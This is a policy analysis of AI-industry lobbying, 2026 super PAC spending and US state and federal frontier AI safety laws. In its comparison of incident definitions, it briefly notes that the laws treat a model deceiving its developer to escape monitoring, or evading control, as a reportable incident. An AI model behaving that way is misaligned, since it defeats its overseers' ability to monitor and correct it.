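Lobbying and election spending can keep a subject off the agenda. A committee chair who never schedules a hearing doesn't have to defend the decision or vote against anything. In *Buying Time* (1990), Richard Hall and Frank Wayman found that contributions to members of House committees were more closely tied to how hard they worked on a bill than to how they voted. Pressure from outside Congress can also stop a hearing. According to *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day*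 (2026), by the campaign group Issue One, the White House intervened that year to spare the heads of Meta and Alphabet from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July.

Lobbyists also draft legislative text for congressional offices. These offices have small staffs, and one that agrees with a company may gladly accept an amendment the company has written. Hall and Alan Deardorff called this kind of lobbying a "legislative subsidy" because it helps allies do more and doesn't try to persuade opponents. A few words can change what a bill does. According to Issue One, Meta tried to add language to the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry immunity from lawsuits over child safety and privacy.

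Fear of election spending can influence lawmakers even if no money is spent. Suppose a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, has $20 million, enough to spend $5 million in each of four races. If 100 lawmakers are considering supporting a bill it opposes, each has a 4% chance of facing its advertisements. If the advertisements would cut a lawmaker's chance of re-election by ten percentage points, supporting the bill lowers that chance by 0.4 points on average. That is a small loss, but she may gain even less from voters for preventing a disaster they never see.

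In general, a lawmaker who cares only about re-election will not support the bill if the expected damage from the advertisements, pd, is greater than g, where p is her chance of facing them, d is the damage they would do and g is what she gains by supporting the bill. The super PAC can raise p to nearly one for the bill's author by spending on only one race, and other members may then decide not to write such a bill.

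### The lobbying on Waxman-Markey

*The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) gives the best estimate of how lobbying affected a major bill on a long-term risk, the Waxman-Markey climate bill of 2009. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14% of all federal lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010 (Meng, 2019, *Learning from past climate policy failures*).

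To estimate the effect, Meng and Rode needed to know how much each company stood to gain or lose from the bill. Companies have reasons to exaggerate, so the two economists used share prices rather than the companies' own claims. At the time, people could bet on whether the United States would adopt cap and trade, and the betting prices gave a daily estimate of the bill's chances. The economists checked whether each company's shares rose or fell when those chances improved (emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy*).

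Suppose a coal company's shares typically fall by 0.5%, relative to the rest of the market, when the bill's chances rise by ten percentage points. Investors then apparently expect passage to cost the company about 5% of its value, so a company worth $10 billion has $500 million at stake. *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy*, an earlier paper by Meng, used this approach and estimated that the bill would have reduced the value of listed companies by $150 billion in total.

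Meng and Rode then matched these stakes with lobbying records. The companies that expected to gain from the bill outspent those that expected to lose, but the expected losers' lobbying was more effective. Meng and Rode used a game-theoretic model, in which both sides choose how much to spend, to estimate that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42% (EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*). They valued this drop at $60 billion in expected climate damage, in 2018 dollars, which implies that the whole bill would have prevented about $460 billion in damage.

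The estimate covers publicly listed companies, which accounted for about 86% of the lobbying money, but not private firms or advocacy groups. Meng and Rode also couldn't be certain how events such as the BP oil spill, the rise of the Tea Party and Senator Ted Kennedy's death affected the bill, according to Contrary Magazine's *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*. The 13-point figure also depends on their model of how companies compete, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

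Even if the estimate is right, the bill would have been only slightly more likely than not to pass without any lobbying. Lobbying therefore adds to the explanation based on the Republican shift and the 60-vote rule but doesn't replace it. The finding about winners and losers is more useful for other subjects, because it means the side with more money can still have less influence. One likely reason is that opponents can block a bill at any one veto point, while supporters have to get it past all of them.

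A cap-and-trade law can give some permits away for free. Meng and Rode also calculated that giving them to carefully chosen companies would have weakened the opposition and improved the bill's chances.

### What AI companies spend on lobbying

Meta spends the most on federal lobbying of any company active in AI. It reported $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) lists nearly $6 million for the second quarter and $5.9 million for the third. Meta's first-quarter spending was about $900,000 lower than a year earlier, so the recent growth has come from other companies.

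The 2025 figures for the companies below come from Raw Story, *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* and Quartz (2026). The 2026 figures are sums of quarterly amounts from Tech Oversight (2026) and Issue One.

| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $16.6 million | $9.4 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | $5.6 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $2.6 million |
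| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | Nearly $3 million | $2.2 million |

Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Four years earlier, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists. By the second quarter of 2026, those three, Meta and two other companies were paying 324 federal lobbyists, about three for every five members of Congress.

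Lobbying spending rose again in the third quarter. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 23% from the second quarter. That growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same companies add up to $4.4 million. The two groups must be counting differently, so comparing one group's figure with the other's would exaggerate or hide the growth.

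Company totals are also a poor measure of lobbying on AI safety. They cover everything a company lobbies on, which for Anthropic in the second quarter included export controls and cybersecurity as well as safety standards (Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026)). Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) measured AI lobbying by subject and found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. That total includes work on chips, government contracts and every other AI issue, yet it is much less than the roughly $350 million a year that companies spent on Waxman-Markey alone, even before adjusting for inflation.

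### The bill Anthropic drafted

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a frontier AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Companies rarely disclose the text they offer lawmakers, so the draft is better evidence of what Anthropic wanted than its public statements are.

The draft AI safety bill that Anthropic reportedly pitched to Congress would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, test developers and their models periodically, and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the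 evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)).

The casualty and damage figures match those in California's SB 53, where they help define the risks that developers must assess. The draft instead used them to limit when the government could stop a model, and it also required the risk to be imminent. An official who thought a model had a 5% chance of helping someone make a biological weapon within two years might be unable to meet that test.

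Safety advocates reacted angrily to Anthropic's draft AI safety bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. He argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model, and that passing it could forestall stronger rules. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded its wording on this was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

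Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had published the underlying ideas months earlier and that policymakers had asked to see them as a bill. He said the draft left out some measures Anthropic would like in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that a draft bill need not contain everything a company wants, but he thought it was a bad sign that Anthropic had started with such weak terms.

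Mowshowitz's concern about starting points is reasonable, because later negotiators may treat anything stricter as a concession by the company. No federal law requires outside evaluation of frontier models, though, so the draft would have added some duties. The draft fits the worry that companies seek weak rules better than the worry that they seek strict rules to keep out small competitors. It is only one draft from one company, and the leak let critics respond before Congress acted on it.

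### Two super PAC networks

The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. It supports light regulation and a single national AI law that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

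It followed the model of Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Fairshake raised a huge sum and spent it opposing candidates who were against the industry's preferred rules and supporting friendly candidates in both parties.

Public First began a few months after Leading the Future, which it was formed to oppose, and says it supports tighter regulation. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic has given $40 million to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, according to Gage. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company stipulated that its money could not go toward elections. Such a gift can still free up other donors' money for elections.

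AI companies, executives and investors were therefore funding both sides. This weakens the idea that the industry spends only to prevent regulation, but it doesn't mean either side represents the public impartially. Anthropic has its own commercial interest in which safety law passes, as critics of its draft pointed out.

### The primary in New York's 12th district

The networks' biggest contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had written New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. As the law's author, he was someone an opposing super PAC would want to make an example of.

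Sledge reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Stan gives somewhat higher figures, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spending about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Bores, a lawmaker who had regulated AI, lost his race, and Leading the Future could claim to have defeated him. But the side supporting him spent nearly twice as much as the side opposing him, so the result is poor evidence that money decided the race. The winner did not oppose AI regulation either. Bores said afterward that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)).

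### The November results

After the primaries, the AI super PACs mostly avoided close races. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future had $34 million on hand and had spent $7.4 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Observers told Sledge that the industry had realized how unpopular it was. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen said the companies had underestimated how much people hated the data center buildout.

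By Gage's count, the candidates Leading the Future backed lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. The most expensive was the South Carolina Senate race, where Democrat Annie Andrews beat Republican Darline Graham, whom she had nicknamed "Data Center Darline." Its candidates won in safe seats and in Florida's 25th district, where it backed Democrat Jared Moskowitz and Public First backed his Republican opponent.

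The Democrats Public First supported did better than the Republicans. Four of the Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 as a state senator. Four of the Republicans lost, and only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won.

Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, spent money against candidates they considered too friendly to the industry. Guardrails Alliance draws on AI-industry employees and teachers' unions, and says its goal is to make AI money "politically toxic." All ten candidates the groups targeted lost, including Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who was on both lists.

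Published totals for election spending differ widely, mainly because they cover different groups and periods.

| Total | Whose spending | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million (Sledge) | Leading the Future and Public First | Congressional primaries only |
| $72.3 million (Gage) | All AI-focused super PACs | Independent spending reported to the Federal Election Commission by November 6 |
| $79 million (Stan) | AI super PACs counted by Tech Influence Watch | 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle |
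| $250 million (White) | AI and cryptocurrency groups together | The midterms as a whole |

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives the largest figure, and most of that money came from the cryptocurrency industry. Totals vary by source even for a single race. The network spent $3.2 million for Graham according to federal records, $4.8 million according to press reports, and nearly $4.1 million according to White, whose count includes the primary runoff.

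Gage attributes $27.9 million of her total to Leading the Future's side and $44.4 million, or about 61%, to groups that want more regulation. None of the four totals includes state elections, even though states have passed most of the country's AI laws. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group has alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules.

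### Safe winners and success rates

A super PAC can make itself look powerful by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in about 92% of its 2026 races. But its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored and only 10 of the 18 competitive races, as White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

If a group wins all s of its safe races and a share w of its c competitive ones, its overall success rate is (s + wc)/(s + c). By White's figures, Fairshake won 84 of 92 races, or 91%. It would still have had a success rate of 80% if it had lost every competitive race. Leading the Future's wins in safe seats are similarly poor evidence that it can get candidates elected.

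Money spent on candidates who would have won anyway may still buy goodwill in Congress. A member may be grateful for the support, or may hope for help in a future primary.

### Did the money decide any races?

The November results look more like a Democratic wave than the work of any super PAC. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and nine of the ten candidates that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted were Republicans. Public First supported candidates in both parties. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, as we would expect if party mattered much more than the group's money.

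The money may still have had an effect. Super PACs choose their races, and if they spend more to help candidates in trouble, their spending would look less effective than it was. The economist Steven Levitt partly avoided this problem in a 1994 study of House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. He found that extra spending had very little effect on the result.

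Money may matter more in primaries, where voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates. The cryptocurrency industry spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs in 2026, and $30.8 million of it went to the winning side. Some of the candidates it helped would have won anyway, so this is weak evidence that the spending affected the results.

### Did the threat deter lawmakers?

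A super PAC can lose most of its races and still get what it wants if lawmakers are afraid of it. Such fear is hard to detect, because a member who decides not to sponsor a bill leaves no record. White thinks much of these groups' power in Congress comes from this fear, and that the November losses have reduced it. The Democrat Sherrod Brown won his race to return to the Senate even though cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million to stop him. Fairshake had taken credit for his defeat two years earlier.

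Members of Congress clearly stayed active on AI despite the threat. They had introduced at least 99 AI-related bills by October, about half aimed at reducing harms, according to POGO. Dozens of members called for urgent action in September, when Leading the Future still had tens of millions of dollars to spend. But introducing a bill or signing a letter is easier than voting for strict rules. When the Senate talks stalled that month, negotiators cited the election calendar and disagreements about the bill, and a senator worried about a super PAC would have had little reason to say so.

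By November, lawmakers had reason to think that the advertisements did less damage than they had feared and that voters were more interested in AI, so d in the earlier formula had fallen and g had risen. Some candidates may now be more afraid of taking the industry's money than of having it spent against them. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

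Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is planning for 2028. The new Congress will offer a better test of whether the threat of its spending deters members from supporting strict AI bills. If retiring members support these bills more often than similar members who are running again, fear of election spending would be one plausible explanation, though retiring members also have less reason to worry about voters and party leaders.

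## Frontier AI safety bills in California, New York and Illinois

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, the first frontier AI safety bill to reach an American governor. Over the next two years, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a law with lighter duties. Illinois, the last of the three, brought back outside audits, which SB 1047 would have required from 2026.

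### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, then a state senator from San Francisco, introduced *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) in February 2024. The final text covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the threshold for operations every year.

Before training a model, developers had to put in place protections against theft and a way to shut the model down fully, and write a safety protocol explaining how they would test it. Before releasing the model or putting it to ordinary use themselves, they had to assess whether it could cause or help cause a "critical harm." These harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack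 on critical infrastructure or from a crime that the model committed with little human oversight.

The most important provision banned developers from using or releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable" risk of critical harm. Developers also had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, a standard courts already apply in negligence cases. A court could consider how good a developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models.

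The shutdown requirement applied only to training and to copies the developer controlled, so a company that published its model for anyone to download would not have had to disable copies on other people's computers. But its duty of care extended to many copies that others had modified, which was a more serious worry for such companies.

The state attorney general could sue for damages or ask a court to stop a release. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, but they applied only if the violation caused injury, damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Suppose a developer spent $1 billion on that computing, skipped a required test, and thought there was a 1% chance that this would lead to one of these outcomes. Its expected fine for a first violation would be at most $1 million. The power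 to ask a court to stop a release was therefore probably a stronger safeguard than the fines. Damages could have been much larger, but a catastrophe could cost far more than a company is able to pay.

### Amendments and votes

The Senate first passed the bill on May 21, 2024, by 32 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). Opposition grew over the summer, and in August Wiener accepted several amendments, some of which Anthropic had requested. Lawmakers removed perjury charges for false statements to the state and replaced a proposed regulatory division with a smaller board. They also limited the attorney general's power to seek fines before harm occurred.

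Another amendment replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the duty of reasonable care. The change weakened the bill but made it clearer, because courts have long experience with reasonable care, while "reasonable assurance" might have meant something close to a guarantee.

The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the changes 30 to 9 the next day. Some news reports give lower counts for the Assembly, probably because its members can add their votes after the roll call. Nine senators voted against the bill in August, compared with one in May, even though it had since become weaker.

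The bill's supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. After the August amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that the company was not certain. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should set such rules for the whole country.

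### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur." But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a "false sense of security," since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticized it for ignoring whether people were using a model in a high-risk setting and for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

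The first objection suggests covering more models, and the second suggests covering fewer uses. The two are consistent if the state should regulate how people use AI rather than how companies build it. Rules on use can work for a hospital or a bank, but someone making a biological weapon will ignore them. Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that developers who have built a dangerous system can't enforce limits on how people use it.

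Newsom cast doubt on his objection about size a year later by signing SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also ignores the setting in which people use a model. His complaint that SB 1047 was not based on evidence about where AI was heading is more believable, because SB 53 followed an expert report and imposed lighter duties.

Industry lobbying is another possible explanation, as the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) suggests. Many of the richest companies in the state opposed the bill, and Andreessen Horowitz reportedly hired a lobbyist who was a friend of the governor. Newsom said at a technology conference that month that the bill could have a "chilling effect," especially on open-source developers. He also vetoed other bills that would have burdened technology companies, while signing a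 series of AI bills that mostly did not. This pattern suggests that he gave great weight to companies' costs, but it doesn't show whether lobbyists persuaded him or he already agreed with them.

Eight House Democrats from California also wrote to Newsom in August asking him to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, criticized it publicly. The eight argued that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes while federal experts were still working out how to test models. In his veto message, Newsom similarly praised bills on "specific, known risks" and pointed to the work of the federal AI Safety Institute. The letter at least made it easier for Newsom, a Democrat, to veto a bill from his own party. But some of the signers represented Silicon Valley, so it is hard to separate their influence from the industry's.

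The evidence that Newsom's ambitions influenced his decision is only circumstantial. Many people expected him to run for president in 2028, when he would want the support of wealthy technology donors. But polls by the bill's supporters found that it was popular with voters, so ambition could have been a reason either to sign it or to veto it, which makes it a weak explanation for his choice.

These explanations for Newsom's veto of SB 1047 overlap too much to rank with confidence. He most likely vetoed the bill because it was stricter than much of the industry would accept and he either shared or deferred to the industry's view. Companies and members of Congress objected mainly to the bill's strict duties, and the law Newsom signed a year later omitted most of those duties.

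Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble," according to the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener. An override required 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly, where only 48 members had voted for the bill. California's legislature has not overridden a veto in more than forty years.

### The expert report and SB 53

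On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the computer scientist Jennifer Chayes would help the state develop rules for AI. The three academics led a working group that published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

The group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports. It also favored assessments by independent experts. It took no position on any particular bill, but it viewed computing thresholds more favorably than Newsom had in his veto message. It called training compute the most attractive cost-based threshold, though it thought lawmakers should usually combine it with other measures.

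Wiener was already working on a new bill, SB 53, which began in January 2025 with protections for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing cluster. In July he added transparency rules based on the report, and Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Members of the public can also report possible safety incidents to the state's emergency office (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

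SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it has published, and the developer can be fined if it doesn't. The law has no general duty of care and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. The law makes it harder for a company to quietly abandon a safety promise, but lets the company decide how much to promise.

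### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. The version it passed was closer to SB 1047. It banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law. New York governors often bargain this way, and the legislature passes the promised changes the following year. The amendments became law in March 2026. They removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. But New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting serious safety incidents, while California allows 15 days.

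### Illinois brings back audits

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 on May 21, 2026, after adopting four floor amendments, and the legislature gave final approval on May 29 (Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026)). The House voted 110 to 0 for it (Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* (2026)). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said it aimed to have safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*).

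Most of Illinois's law follows California's and New York's. The main addition is a yearly audit of large frontier developers, starting in January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer may not make payment depend on the results. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

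Developers still choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Illinois's law already charges large developers fees to cover the state's costs, so the state could have assigned the auditors and paid them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment. There may also be few qualified auditors at first. Latham & Watkins expects ordinary auditing firms may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence.

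The audit is also limited to whether the developer followed its own framework. If the framework says the developer will check whether a model can help make a biological weapon by asking it 50 questions, the auditor has to report whether the developer asked them, but does not have to say whether 50 questions are enough. Under SB 1047, auditors would have looked beyond the developer's own promises and also checked whether it had taken reasonable care and had avoided releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. That job would have been harder and more subjective.

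Developers can comply with a federal standard instead of the Illinois law, but only if that standard is substantially equivalent and also requires independent audits (the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Another Illinois bill that year, SB 3444, would have offered an easier alternative by treating developers as compliant if they agreed to follow the European Union's safety requirements or signed a suitable agreement with a federal agency (the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*).

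California returned to outside assessment in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said it put one of the expert report's main recommendations into law (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The law sets standards for independent organizations that assess AI models, but developers don't have to use them. An earlier version would have created a commission to write the standards (California State Assembly committee analysis), but the final law gives the work to an existing agency. Newsom also signed a bill creating a state registry of AI auditors (CIO Dive).

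### The four measures compared

The table compares SB 1047 as the legislature passed it with the three enacted laws. The RAISE Act column includes the 2026 amendments.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety duty | Take reasonable care, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
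| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Developers with the main duties | Those whose model took over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Those with a model over 10^26 operations and revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
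| Liability to the state | Fines, damages and court orders | Fines | Fines | Fines |
| Mandatory outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum fines | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 2025, with audits and the largest fines from 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

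The change from training cost to revenue exempts some frontier developers from some duties. A startup could raise and spend $1 billion on training a frontier model before selling anything. SB 1047 would have imposed its full duties on that company. The three enacted laws would require it to publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework, or an audit in Illinois, until its revenue passed $500 million.

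The definition of an incident also became narrower. SB 1047 would have required a report if a model, acting on its own, did something no user had asked for and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. In Illinois, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. California's SB 53 uses nearly the same definition. Nobody was reported hurt in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of summer 2026, so SB 1047 would have given California a better argument for demanding a report than SB 53 did.

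### Dilution or learning?

Lawmakers removed or weakened most of SB 1047's strictest provisions. A later bill can be weaker because lawmakers have learned that an earlier one was flawed, so the best way to judge these changes is to ask why lawmakers made each one.

New York is the clearest case of dilution, because the legislature had already approved the ban and the higher fines before the governor insisted on changing them. California's decision to leave audits out of SB 53 also looks like dilution, because the expert report favored independent assessment and lawmakers dropped the audit requirement to address opponents' concerns.

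The case for dropping the ban on unreasonable risk is stronger. In 2024, there was no agreed method for measuring the risk that a model would help cause a catastrophe, so developers could not be sure in advance what a court would consider unreasonable. But courts apply similar standards to other products, and their rulings gradually clarify them. No state tried the ban, so there was no evidence that it worked badly.

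Other changes look more like lawmakers learning from earlier bills. California now requires large developers to send it regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, where a dangerous system might first cause harm. SB 1047 required only an assessment before such use. New York then set a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, and Illinois added audits to the framework it had borrowed. From 2029, Illinois's emergency agency will also publish anonymized information about incidents every year, and it can recommend changes to the law. This fits Collingridge's advice to start with measures that are easy to correct.

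The enacted California and New York laws mostly weakened what SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act had proposed, while the additions since then show some learning. Starting with a modest law also made it easier for other states to copy and extend it, but it delayed audits. SB 1047 would have required them from January 2026, two years before Illinois will, and the most capable models are improving quickly in the meantime.

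Signing SB 1047 might have backfired, for example by leading companies to challenge it in court or provoking Congress to override it sooner. But Congress nearly blocked state AI laws in 2025 anyway, so a milder approach did not prevent that threat.

### What does company support show?

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and supported SB 315 two years later. Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed and supported SB 315. Critics could take the companies' support as evidence that the newer laws are too weak to bother them, and supporters as evidence that lawmakers found workable rules.

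The size of the fines supports the critics' case. The $3 million maximum in Illinois is less than three hours' revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue. If following its own framework would delay a valuable release by a month, the company would find it much cheaper to pay the fine. Damage to its reputation might matter more than the money, especially if an auditor's report made the violation public.

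Companies' support for SB 315, which is stricter than SB 53, suggests that they do not back only the weakest rules available. Large developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily and had hired outside evaluators for some of their models. A law requiring these practices costs them less than it costs a rival that has avoided them, and it prevents competitors from gaining an advantage by skipping them. A careful company could reasonably support such a law for both public-spirited and commercial reasons.

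Companies may also want the states to settle on one set of rules. Latham & Watkins expects that developers already complying in California and New York will need to make only modest changes to meet most of the Illinois requirements. Supporting a law similar to the ones they already follow may help companies avoid a stricter one later.

The unanimous House vote doesn't settle how good the Illinois law is, because legislators find it easy to vote for a bill that both parties and the leading companies support, even if it is nearly useless. Illinois Senate Republicans also promoted the law in *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

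The laws are better judged by whether they change what developers do than by whether companies support them. SB 53 would have done so if, for instance, a company delayed a release because its published framework required more testing. The Illinois audits would have done so if auditors found serious violations and developers corrected them. But if auditors find nothing wrong, the result will be hard to interpret, because the developer may have been careful or may have promised very little.

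## Frontier AI bills in the US Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had neither extended the duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws to the whole country nor overridden those laws. Since 2023, federal policy on frontier AI has come mostly from presidents, and a new president can revoke a predecessor's orders in a day.

### From the first hearings to a revoked order

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models. The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing system that September. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held private forums on AI the same autumn. In May 2024, he and three colleagues called for $32 billion a year for AI research and development in a "roadmap" that left most safety rules to the committees. A later Senate bill would have created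 an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing, according to the text on GovInfo. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

President Biden acted without Congress in October 2023, issuing an executive order that relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies for national defense. Companies using more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to tell the Commerce Department about their plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. The order gave nobody the power to stop a model's release. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to require these reports on a regular schedule, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term.

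The AI Safety Institute's voluntary testing of models continued, though the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). State lawmakers had also adopted the 10^26 threshold. But companies no longer had to report anything to the federal government under the order.

If the reporting duty had been in a statute, Trump would have needed Congress to repeal it, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate. He could still have weakened it by cutting staff or declining to enforce it, but a later president could have resumed enforcement without a new law.

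### The moratorium and the December order

In May 2025 the House passed its version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with a clause barring states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The clause included no federal safety rules to replace them. Republicans used reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. To fit the rules for budget bills, Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money.

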